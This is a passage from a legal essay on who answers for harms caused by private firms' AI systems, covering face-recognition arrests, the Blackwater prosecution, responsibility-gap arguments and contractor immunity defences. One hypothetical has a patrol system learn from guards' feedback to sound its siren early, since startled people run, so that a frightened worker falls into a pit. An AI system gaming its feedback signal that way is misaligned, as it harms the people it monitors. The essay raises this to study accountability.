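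These rules protect only what people can reasonably expect to keep private, which usually doesn't include their faces in a shop. They matter more for a worker's locker or a long record of someone's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location data, even though a phone company held it. Judges disagree about whether that reasoning covers camera networks that read number plates. Koebler (2026), in *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional*, reported one ruling against an officer who saw a driver go by and then looked her up on the network of Flock, a private company. That same week, *Judge Upholds Calif. City's Use of Police License Plate Reader Data* (2026) reported that a judge in Santa Clara County had dismissed a lawsuit seeking to make San Jose police get warrants for such searches.

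A private search can also lose its exemption if the government encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including some that federal rules permitted but didn't require. In Reno, police officers would ask the Peppermill casino to identify suspects with its face recognition software, according to court filings that Biometric Update describes. A casino that runs a search because the police asked looks much more like their agent than one checking its own guests.

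### When the alert reaches the police

The Constitution binds police officers whatever the source of their information, so its limits first apply to a private alert when a firm hands a suspect over to the police. When the Peppermill's guards handed over Jason Killinger, he was carrying several identity documents that contradicted the casino's face match. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to make the arrest so that fingerprints could establish Killinger's identity. The officer also suspected that Killinger was conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department, which issues driving licences. The officer later testified that Reno police customarily accepted face matches from reputable businesses as identification.

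That custom matters legally because a city is liable under Section 1983 only for its own policies, customs or failures, such as poor training. In March 2026 the judge allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant. Reno police cited or took away 168 people after face matches at the Peppermill, according to *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* (Conneller, 2026). The city says that only 16 of those cases came before Killinger's arrest, which helps its defence because he must show that it had reason to know its training was inadequate. By that count, police acted on the casino's matches about 150 times after it. Nobody knows how many of the matches were wrong, which is why Killinger wants the names. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since taken up his case, according to *Civil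 liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026).

The arrangement resembles the one in the Texas supermarket case. If the casino hadn't settled, a court might have had to decide whether supplying names that the police didn't check made the casino a state actor.

### The Osorio ruling

The Kentucky ruling of November 2026 against arrests based only on an AI system's conclusion is the strongest support so far for people in Killinger's position. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, was looking for a man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Face recognition software pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio, and Kilmer got a warrant. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

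A warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer misled the judge who signed it. According to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued this warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time, and argued that Osorio hadn't shown such a violation. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage, when a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can raise the defence again once both sides have presented evidence. Osorio says the police department's own policy treated face matches only as leads. A policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which represents the state's municipalities, likewise says that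 face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Such policies don't define constitutional rights, but they make it harder for an officer to claim he didn't know the technology's limits.

This reasoning applies regardless of who owns the software. An officer who arrests someone only because a shop's system named them has the same uncorroborated conclusion that Kilmer had, and probably knows less about the quality of the pictures. The ruling therefore implies that police must find further evidence, such as stolen goods, a reliable witness or a matching identity document.

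It is unclear how much evidence police need beyond a face recognition match before they arrest someone. Porcha Woodruff spent ten hours in a Detroit jail when she was eight months pregnant, after face recognition helped make her a carjacking suspect. The victim had also picked her out of a set of photographs. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. This kind of corroboration is weak, because software that searches for a lookalike will often find someone a witness also mistakes for the culprit. A private firm can also supply the corroboration. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, the ACLU (2026) quotes a bank investigator's memo to a Maryland detective. Face recognition had suggested Williams as a suspect in a fraud, and the investigator wrote that comparing arrest photos with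 the bank's footage had "resulted in the identification of Williams". A detective who reads such a memo may count the software's match and the investigator's comparison as two pieces of evidence, when both rest on the same doubtful resemblance.

Officers can also leave evidence that contradicts a match out of a warrant application. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, over an attempted child abduction after a 93% facial recognition match. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes his complaint, which alleges that other face searches contradicted the match, that license plate readers had no record of his vehicles, and that the judge who signed the warrant saw none of this.

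Meredith's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and the question remains unsettled, as an Ohio case shows. In *State v. Tolbert*, a trial judge treated a face match like an anonymous tip and excluded the evidence police had found with a warrant based on the match. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. In April 2026, the NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers, filed a brief arguing that a match can't be a positive identification.

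The comparison with a tip matters for brief stops as well as arrests. Police need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause, to stop and question someone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous call about a young man with a gun didn't justify stopping and searching him. The students in Baltimore County could argue that a cancelled gun alert was even weaker grounds for a stop. The police would reply that the report reached them from a school principal. Osorio's case doesn't settle this. It also doesn't decide what a private guard may do with a match, because the Fourth Amendment bound only the detective.

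### Would private guards get qualified immunity?

If a court treated a security company's guard as a state actor, the guard would have a police officer's constitutional duties but perhaps not an officer's immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a prisoner in a privately run Tennessee prison sued two guards for injuring him with overly tight restraints. The Supreme Court denied them qualified immunity by five votes to four. It found no established tradition of immunity for private jailers, and it reasoned that officials have immunity chiefly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make them timid. The majority thought competition already discouraged timidity in private firms, because a company with timid guards could lose its contract to a rival, while one with brutal guards would pay damages and higher costs. It added that firms could offset their guards' risk of being sued by buying insurance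 and raising wages.

Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the private guards did the same work as public ones, and that a prison's customer is the government, which may not choose among contractors as carefully as the majority supposed. His doubt applies even more strongly to false alerts, because if the people a firm wrongly stops seldom sue, aggressive guarding costs the firm almost nothing.

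The majority limited its ruling to a profit-seeking firm that ran a large operation with little government supervision. That description fits most security companies better than it fits a single contractor working beside police officers. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted immunity to a private lawyer whom a city had hired to help with one investigation. The Yearsley defense is separate and shields some contractors that did only what the government validly told them to do.

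Most federal appeals courts hold that a private firm, like a city, is liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A firm can often avoid liability for a guard's violence by blaming the guard's personal decision. It would struggle to make that argument about a system it had set to send a guard whenever it finds a match, because the setting is a company policy. No court appears to have ruled on whether such a setting counts as a policy.

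### The European duty to protect

The European Convention on Human Rights binds states too, but it also requires them to protect people from some private wrongs. The US Supreme Court has largely rejected such a duty. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), it held that a county had not violated the Constitution by failing to protect a boy from his father, even though it had reason to think the father was beating him.

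In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered how far this duty extends to private cameras. A supermarket manager near Barcelona noticed stock losses of up to about €25,000 a month. He put up visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. He then dismissed the employees whom the hidden cameras had filmed stealing. Five of them complained that Spain had failed to protect their right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention.

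The judges asked whether Spain's courts had properly weighed the intrusion against the reasons for it. They considered how long the filming lasted, who saw the footage, whether a milder measure would have worked and whether the workers had been warned. They found no violation, by 14 votes to three. The filming had lasted ten days and covered a public area, and the shop had strong grounds to suspect organised theft. The workers could also have complained to Spain's data protection authority about the missing warning, but hadn't.

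A shopper wrongly placed on a watchlist could use the same reasoning against the state, but not against the shop, because only states can be defendants in Strasbourg. The shopper would first have to try the national courts. This differs from attribution, the international rule that treats some private acts as the state's own, because Spain would have had to answer for its own failure to protect the workers even though a supermarket owned the cameras. Spain won largely because its law gave the workers somewhere to complain. A country that let shops share secret watchlists indefinitely and gave people no way to challenge an entry would have a much harder case to defend.

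## Can anyone be convicted when no person made the decision?

Lawsuits, fines and human rights complaints can cost a firm money or push a state to change its laws, but only a criminal court can convict someone and send them to prison. The prosecutor must usually prove what a particular person did and what they knew or intended. No court appears to have convicted anyone over violence triggered by a private firm's AI system, so the best evidence of how hard such a case would be comes from prosecutions of human guards.

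### The shootings at Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat. Blackwater, a private security company protecting the diplomat under a contract with the US State Department, sent a support team called Raven 23 to help with the evacuation. The team's shift leader ignored his orders and took its four armoured vehicles to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, where the guards and Iraqi police stopped the traffic. A few minutes later someone in the convoy shot Ahmed Al-Rubia'y, a medical student who was driving his mother in a white Kia. Guards then fired rifles and grenades into the car, killing her too, and went on shooting at people who were hiding or running away, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Slatten* (D.C. Circuit, 2017).

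Fourteen Iraqi civilians died, including boys aged 9 and 11, and the guards wounded at least 17 others. Seven of the 19 men in the convoy fired, according to *Former Blackwater Employee Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Murder in 2007 Shooting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia). The guards said insurgents had attacked them, but two American colonels who examined the square within an hour found American shell casings and no sign of an insurgent attack.

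Days before the shooting, a Blackwater intelligence analyst had flagged the white Kia as a type of car that bombers might use. This was a kind of watchlist entry, made without software, and it matched the cars of many innocent drivers.

### Which court could try the guards?

Iraq's government wanted to try the guards in Iraq (WBUR, 2009), but Order 17 made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi arrest and trial for acts they performed under their contracts. The Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led body that governed Iraq after the 2003 invasion, had issued the revised order a day before it handed over power. A prosecutor could argue that shooting unarmed people was not part of a guarding contract, but if the contractor's home state certified that it was, Iraqi courts had to accept the certificate. Only the home state could waive the immunity, and it had to do so in writing.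 The home state could still prosecute its own contractors, so the case against the guards depended on American law.

Most American criminal law doesn't apply abroad. Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) in 2000 so that federal courts could try civilians who committed serious crimes overseas while working for or accompanying the armed forces. At first, the only contractors it covered were the Defense Department's. After contractors hired by the Interior Department were implicated in the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, Congress extended the law in 2004 to other agencies' contractors, "to the extent" that their employment related to supporting the Defense Department's mission.

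The D.C. Circuit rejected the Blackwater guards' argument that protecting diplomats was not part of the military's mission in Iraq. By 2007 the military was trying to rebuild the country as well as fight insurgents, the diplomats were helping, and Blackwater had taken over escort work that had tied up army platoons. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in May 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Slough v. United States* (2018). The reasoning wouldn't help a foreign worker injured by an American guard at a private mine, because the guard would have no connection with the armed forces.

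### From dismissal to pardon

Within hours of the shooting, State Department agents interviewed the whole team. Two days later the guards gave written statements on a form. It included a warning that they could be dismissed if they refused and a promise that their answers could not be used to prosecute them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, bars prosecutors from using such statements or anything they learn from them. But someone leaked the statements, and ABC News published one in full. Two guards who were willing to testify against their colleagues read some of the statements, and a third may have.

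The prosecutors also sought out the statements, although senior colleagues had warned them not to. After a three-week hearing in *United States v. Slough*, the trial judge found that the prosecutors had used the statements to choose charges, follow leads and obtain the indictment, and he dismissed the case against all five defendants (Urbina, 2009).

In 2011 the appeals court revived the case. The court agreed that the government had compelled the statements, but ordered a closer look at how far they had tainted the evidence against each man. The government appointed new prosecutors, who missed the five-year deadline for charging Nicholas Slatten, the team's sniper, with manslaughter. When the appeals court threw out that charge, they charged him with first-degree murder, which has no deadline.

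In October 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and other offences. Slatten received a life sentence. The others received 30 years and a day, because a firearms law set a minimum of 30 years. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that this minimum was cruel and unusual punishment in their case. It also ordered a new trial for Slatten, because the jury should have heard that Slough had told investigators he himself shot the Kia's driver. Slatten could use that statement in his defence even though prosecutors couldn't use it to convict Slough, who had been compelled to make it.

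Slatten's second jury couldn't agree. A third jury convicted him in December 2018, and he again received a life sentence. In September 2019 the other three received new sentences ranging from about twelve and a half to 15 years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019). The judge, Royce Lamberth, said, "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions."

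On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four men. The White House (2020) cited their military service, public support for them and a late disclosure that the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. The Justice Department's notice about the decision, *Presidential Pardons*, explains that a president doesn't need the victims' consent. Prosecutors never charged Blackwater itself with the killings.

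### What would an AI system have changed?

The convictions required identifying who had fired, proving what those men were thinking, and keeping the evidence usable. They also required a court with jurisdiction and a government that stayed interested for more than a decade. An AI system would make it much harder to prove a guilty state of mind and would have mixed effects on the other requirements.

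Even with no software involved, several guards fired south into the same crowd and nobody could say whose bullet hit whom. The appeals court still upheld Liberty's convictions over the victims in that crowd, because the jury could find that he had helped the other gunmen, knowing their shooting was unjustified. It overturned his conviction for the attempted manslaughter of a man shot east of the square, because no evidence connected Liberty to him. In a modern control room, logs might show which operator confirmed an alert and which guard received it, which would be better evidence than shell casings. But the rule that let the jury convict Liberty requires knowledge, and an engineer who trained a face matcher two years earlier hasn't knowingly joined an attack.

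Murder requires malice, which means an intention to kill or a conscious disregard of an extreme risk to life. Mistakenly believing that self-defence was necessary can negate malice, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. Slatten*. Slatten claimed self-defence, and prosecutors answered with testimony that he despised Iraqis and had fired first on earlier missions. If software had marked the Kia he fired on as a car bomb with 90% confidence, he would have had a far better defence. The people who made and ran the software would not have fired at anyone or acted out of hatred.

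Evidence might be easier to use when no person made the decision. The first Blackwater case was dismissed because prosecutors had used forced statements from the guards. A log entry is not forced testimony, and companies in the United States have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so prosecutors can demand their records, though the firm must have kept them.

Remote work makes jurisdiction harder to establish because the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) covers conduct outside the United States. If a guard in Baghdad shoots someone because an operator in Virginia approved a false alert, prosecutors would need another law to charge the operator, who acted inside the United States. The use of software does not affect a president's power to pardon.

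### Which offences could fit?

Nobody can prosecute the software, and the worker can't sue it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents and criminal law, argues that users, developers and deployers each lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. Suppose again that the mine in the gate example is in England. The guard has broken the worker's arm, and prosecutors are deciding whom to charge.

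The guard is the obvious defendant, but criminal law excuses his mistake more readily than civil law does, because his belief that he was in danger doesn't have to be reasonable. A criminal court takes the facts as he honestly believed them to be and asks whether the force he used was proportionate to that danger. Breaking the arm of someone who was only walking along a fence is probably a crime, but it might not be if the alert had wrongly reported a gun and he believed it.

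In England, a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. American definitions are similar. A control-room supervisor who had seen guards injure two wrongly identified workers and still left automatic dispatch on would fit this description. The vendor's engineer would not, if they knew only that some matches would be wrong. The defendant must also have caused the harm, and another adult's free and informed choice to use violence usually breaks the causal link. A guard acting on a false alert isn't fully informed, so the person behind the guard can be easier to convict when the guard is innocent. If a manager deliberately put a rival on the watchlist so that guards would beat him up, the manager would be guilty of the assault even though a machine had passed on the message.

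**Gross negligence manslaughter** is an English offence that doesn't require awareness of the risk. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and broken it so badly, when there was a serious and obvious risk of death, that the failure deserves punishment. The victim must also have died as a result, so the offence can't apply to a broken arm. Even if the worker had died, a manager who never tested the gate could rely on *R v Rose* (2017), in which an optometrist failed to examine a boy's eyes properly and he later died of a condition the examination should have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because courts must judge the risk by what the defendant knew at the time, not by what a proper examination would have shown.

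English courts traditionally convicted a company of an offence that requires a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty. After the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sailed with its bow doors open in 1987 and 193 people died, the manslaughter case against its operator collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one senior person had been reckless. Parliament responded with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is now guilty if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior management played a substantial part in that breach. A decision by senior managers to have guards act on AI matches that nobody had reviewed would fit this test well. But the Act covers only deaths, and only if the fatal harm happens in the United Kingdom or certain places connected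 with it, such as British ships.

Companies are easier to convict under American federal law, because a company can be guilty if any employee commits a crime at work partly for its benefit. One appeals court has let a jury add together what different employees knew. But judges have been much less willing to combine several employees' states of mind into a criminal intent that none of them had.

The most useful English offence for the gate example requires no guilty mind. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer commits a crime by exposing workers or the public to risks it could reasonably have prevented, and the employer must prove that it did what was reasonable.

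A court can convict an organisation of running a dangerous operation even when no individual is guilty of the resulting killing, as the case of Jean Charles de Menezes shows. In July 2005, the day after a failed attack on London's transport system, police officers mistook de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, for one of the bombers and shot him dead on an underground train. Prosecutors decided there wasn't enough evidence to convict any officer. In 2007 a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under the 1974 Act, and the judge fined it £175,000. The jury added that the officer in charge of the operation bore no personal culpability. The same law could apply to the mine and the security company, though a fine for poor safety carries much less stigma than a conviction for violence. In the United States, breaking workplace safety standards is generally a federal crime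 for an ordinary employer only if the employer did so wilfully and an employee died.

Command responsibility means that superiors in war can be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if he should have known what his forces were doing. A civilian superior, which most security company managers would be, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Both must have had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.

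This rule would fit a manager who heard that guards were using alerts as an excuse to shoot civilians and did nothing. It fits a false alert poorly because it requires an underlying crime. If the guard honestly mistook a farmer for a fighter, he may not have committed one. If the machine fired by itself, no subordinate committed one, since a machine can't form the intention that a war crime requires. The court also tries only individuals, so a security company can't be a defendant. A state may have to answer for the same shooting under separate rules on state responsibility.

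### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that these failures go deeper than the wording of the offences. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some harms caused by learning machines are nobody's fault, in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, so they must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
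2. Someone has that control over an ordinary machine. The manual tells operators what it will do, so they answer for its normal use, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
3. A machine that learns on the job changes its own rules. Its makers can't predict what it will do in a particular case, and if it uses a neural network they can't read the rules it has acquired.
4. Operators can't supply the missing control when the machine works too fast for them or has better information than they do.
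5. Society won't give up such machines, because they do things that simpler ones can't.

Some harms will therefore occur for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, and the passenger did nothing wrong.

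The third step doesn't fit the mine very well. Face matchers generally stay the same between updates, and a vendor can measure how often they make mistakes. A manager deciding whether to let the gate send guards only needs to know that it will misidentify about 100 workers a year, as in the earlier calculation, not which ones. Matthias says in a footnote that such statistics don't help because they can't rule out an error in any particular case, but the manager's decision doesn't require that. The first step is also too strict for civil law, which Matthias treats together with morality, because employers routinely pay for wrongs they couldn't control. It fits serious crime much better.

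In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom a court should try for a war crime if an autonomous aircraft, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He considered three candidates. The programmers might have warned the army about the machine's limits, and a truly autonomous machine can make choices they neither wanted nor predicted. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does who fires artillery that may miss, but didn't choose the target. The machine itself can't be responsible unless it can be punished, and it can't be punished unless it can suffer in a way that moves us. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

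Sparrow accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery, and that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while. But he thought the problem would return if that person relied on a machine's information. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer reduces a mass of radar data to icons marked friend or foe. The guard at the mine is in much the same position, because he chose to use force but based his decision on a machine's information.

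### Is it wrong to deploy a machine you can't control?

One reply accepts that nobody controlled the machine's particular act but blames whoever put it to work. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can act independently but aren't fully responsible for what they do. The comparison also helps his critics, because when a child soldier kills, we blame the adults who sent the child to fight. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat.

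How well this reply works depends on what the deployer could have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted that a particular student's hand position outside a Baltimore County school would look like a gun, but a deployer of gun detection software could have predicted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm and that armed police might respond. People are normally to blame for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the details surprise them.

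A harder case would be a patrol system that learns from guards' feedback. Suppose that guards tend to mark an alert as useful if the person ran away. The system learns to sound its siren early, because startled people run, and a frightened worker falls into a pit. The first firm to which this happened, if it had tested the system carefully, might honestly say that nobody foresaw it, but the tenth firm could not. Experience therefore reduces the number of accidents for which nobody is to blame, but never to zero. Blaming every firm that deploys a learning system, on the ground that it should expect something unexpected, would mean blaming everyone who introduces a new machine for whatever it did, and blame would no longer distinguish careful firms from careless ones.

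Even where the reply works, the blame may not match the harm. A manager who carelessly sends out a machine that kills has taken an unreasonable risk, which is less wicked than killing someone on purpose. In the atrocity Sparrow describes, an officer would have been careless, but nobody would have committed murder. Danaher, a legal philosopher, uses the term "retribution gap" for a related mismatch, in which people want to punish someone for a grave wrong but nobody deserves the punishment they want. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reviews this debate and describes it as one between fatalists, who think the gap can't be closed, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope.

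*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that a system that can't govern itself by norms can't share responsibility, which therefore stays with its designers, deployers and operators. The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A lightning strike can't bear responsibility either, and that doesn't make anyone responsible for it. Blaming the operator still requires showing that the operator did something wrong.

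### Can several people share the blame?

Another reply is that looking for a single culprit is a mistake. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that responsibility for a military robot can be divided along the chain of command, as armies already do for soldiers. The gate example supports this. One person supplied the old photograph, another set the threshold, and a third chose to send guards without a review. Each made a small, avoidable mistake. People seem comfortable with dividing responsibility this way. *The Accountability Horizon* cites a study in which members of the public spread it across the humans and machines involved.

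Shared blame is less useful in a criminal court, because each defendant's own conduct must meet the definition of an offence. If three people were each slightly careless, the court can't combine their carelessness to find one of them grossly negligent.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough rank could fill this gap by agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". This could work well for compensation or resignation, and it would give a senior officer a strong reason to check the machine first. It is a much weaker basis for prison, because courts shouldn't punish volunteers for crimes they didn't commit.

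Groups can also make decisions that most of their members disagree with, even without AI. Suppose a security company has three supervisors decide whether to detain a visitor, and its rules require both a convincing face match and a serious past offence. Anna thinks both conditions are met. Ben accepts the match but thinks the offence was trivial. Carla thinks the offence was serious but doubts the match. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one and the guards detain the visitor, although two of the three supervisors would have let the visitor go. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, and reports a proof that such a procedure can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person decides everything. Having two people check every alert can therefore reduce mistakes but make it harder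 to determine who is responsible for them.

### Several gaps

Responsibility takes several forms, and a firm may provide some but not others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can't explain to others why a decision was made, and a public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain themselves to the public. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it.

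*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies this scheme to teams of people and drones in emergencies, and warns that if the wider arrangement is left out, the nearest operator becomes a moral crumple zone. At the mine, the active gap came first, because nobody had the job of reviewing a match before the system sent a guard. The guard then couldn't explain why the worker had been flagged, which is a gap in moral accountability. Someone could still be to blame, because somebody decided that a reviewer wasn't needed.

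### Blame or proof?

The documented cases contain little evidence of a gap in blame. If the published accounts are right, the managers at Rite Aid, the guards at the Peppermill casino and the principal in Baltimore County could all have known better at the time.

Prosecutors would usually lack proof, because the firm holds the records, and they would also lack an offence that fits. Criminal law mostly does not punish ordinary carelessness, whether or not a machine is involved, and the Herald of Free Enterprise prosecution, which involved no AI, failed. The Blackwater case had eyewitnesses, confessions and guards who testified against their colleagues, and it still took seven years to reach a verdict. A case built on a threshold setting and a training manual would start from a weaker position.

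The answer could change as firms give more of the work to AI agents that choose their own methods. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may go on operating after its owner has died, or that someone may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies. Hidden control is still a problem of proof, since a person is in charge but investigators can't find them. An agent that outlives its owner could leave no one to blame, if the owner had taken sensible precautions. A firm guarding a mine is easier to find. With its logs, an English prosecutor could probably show who had been careless, and would probably still charge the company with a safety offence and the guard, if anyone, with the assault.

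## When does working for a government shield the firm?

A firm working for a government may defeat a lawsuit over a false alert even if the logs are complete and the firm was clearly careless. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. A federal contract doesn't give a firm that immunity, but American courts have developed defences that can have the same effect. Under the Yearsley defence, a firm isn't liable for doing what the government validly told it to do. Other defences rely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Most injury claims, such as battery and negligence, arise under state law, so a contractor that proves preemption can defeat them without showing that it acted carefully.

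These are defences to civil claims in American courts, unlike Order 17, which kept contractors in Iraq out of the Iraqi courts.

### Dikes on the Missouri River

W. A. Ross Construction built dikes in the Missouri River for the federal government to make the river easier to navigate. The dikes pushed the current towards the Nebraska bank, where it washed away about 95 acres of the Yearsley family's land. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company was not liable to the family, because Congress had the power to authorise the project and the company had done what the government directed. The Court explained that judges had held government agents liable in the past because the agents had exceeded their authority or the government hadn't validly given it.

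The family could still sue the government in the federal Court of Claims, because the Constitution required it to compensate them if the erosion amounted to a taking of their property. People injured by a contractor's guard usually can't sue the government instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), a 1946 law, lets people sue the United States for its employees' wrongs, but it excludes contractors' wrongs, claims that arise in a foreign country, and claims over military combat in wartime.

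### A helicopter hatch that opened outwards

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky. He argued that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can displace state law in such cases, and sent this one back to the appeals court to clarify whether the evidence met a new test. A manufacturer isn't liable for the design of military equipment if:

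- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment conformed to them, and
- the supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government didn't.

Justice Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means weighing safety against combat effectiveness, and that the FTCA already protects the government from suits over these discretionary decisions. If victims could sue the manufacturer instead, it would refuse to build the design or charge more for it, and juries would still second-guess the military. The requirements of precision and conformity ensure that an official, and not just the manufacturer, considered the feature. The duty to warn removes the manufacturer's incentive to hide a risk to keep the contract.

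Scalia gave two examples of suits that the defence wouldn't stop. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number and they happen to have outward-opening hatches, the government has no particular interest in that feature. If the government buys an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety device that state law requires.

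Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be only a "rubber stamp" from an official who hadn't noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to find it. The majority replied that a design can reflect an official's policy judgment even if the contractor drew it up, and that penalising contractors for taking part in design would discourage them from doing so.

### How the battlefield became a shield

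Iraqis held by the US military at Abu Ghraib prison sued the contractors Titan, which supplied interpreters, and CACI, which supplied interrogators. They alleged that the contractors' employees had beaten, electrocuted and raped them and attacked them with dogs. The trial judge dismissed the claims against Titan because the Army fully controlled its interpreters, but he would have let a jury hear the claims against CACI because it also supervised its own staff. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit rejected both sets of claims by two votes to one.

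Judge Silberman relied on the FTCA's combat exception, which he read as a sign that Congress wanted to keep state injury law off the battlefield altogether, including in suits against contractors. Under his test in *Saleh*, a claim failed if the contractor was integrated into combat activities over which the military retained command. Unlike in *Boyle*, the contractor didn't have to show that the government had approved the very thing the victim complained of.

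Judge Garland dissented in *Saleh v. Titan Corp.*, noting that the plaintiffs didn't claim the military had authorised the abuse and that two administrations had condemned it. He added that the contractors were neither soldiers nor government employees, and that no act of Congress or precedent barred the suits, according to the excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

In 2014 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adopted Silberman's test in the Burn Pit litigation. Soldiers and others had sued the logistics company KBR over smoke from open-air waste burning and unsafe water at bases in Iraq and Afghanistan. The court sent the case back for more evidence, and KBR later won on the separate ground that judges couldn't decide the case without reviewing military decisions. But the test remained in force, and it now covered waste disposal as well as interrogation.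 A firm running a face-matching gate at a base in a war zone could have made a strong claim to the same protection, even if it ran the gate carelessly.

Preemption displaces only state law, so other Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI under the Alien Tort Statute, which is federal.

### GEO's dollar-a-day detainees

The Supreme Court weakened contractors' position twice in 2026, first in a case about a private detention centre. GEO Group runs the centre in Aurora, Colorado, for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It made detainees clean the common areas unpaid and punished those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It paid others $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. Alejandro Menocal, who was held there in 2014, sued on behalf of the detainees, alleging that the cleaning was forced labour and that GEO had unjustly enriched itself through the paid work. He represents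 two groups that together include about 60,000 people (Atkinson, 2026, *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*).

GEO invoked Yearsley and said ICE had directed both policies. The trial judge found no such instruction in the contract. GEO had developed the policies itself, so the case had to go to trial. GEO appealed at once.

In federal court, a party must normally wait until the whole case is over before appealing. An official who claims immunity can appeal earlier, because immunity is a right not to stand trial, and that right would be lost if the trial went ahead. GEO argued that Yearsley gave it the same right, under the name "derivative sovereign immunity". The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on 25 February 2026. All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven agreed on Justice Kagan's opinion, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield,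 Not an Escape Hatch*.

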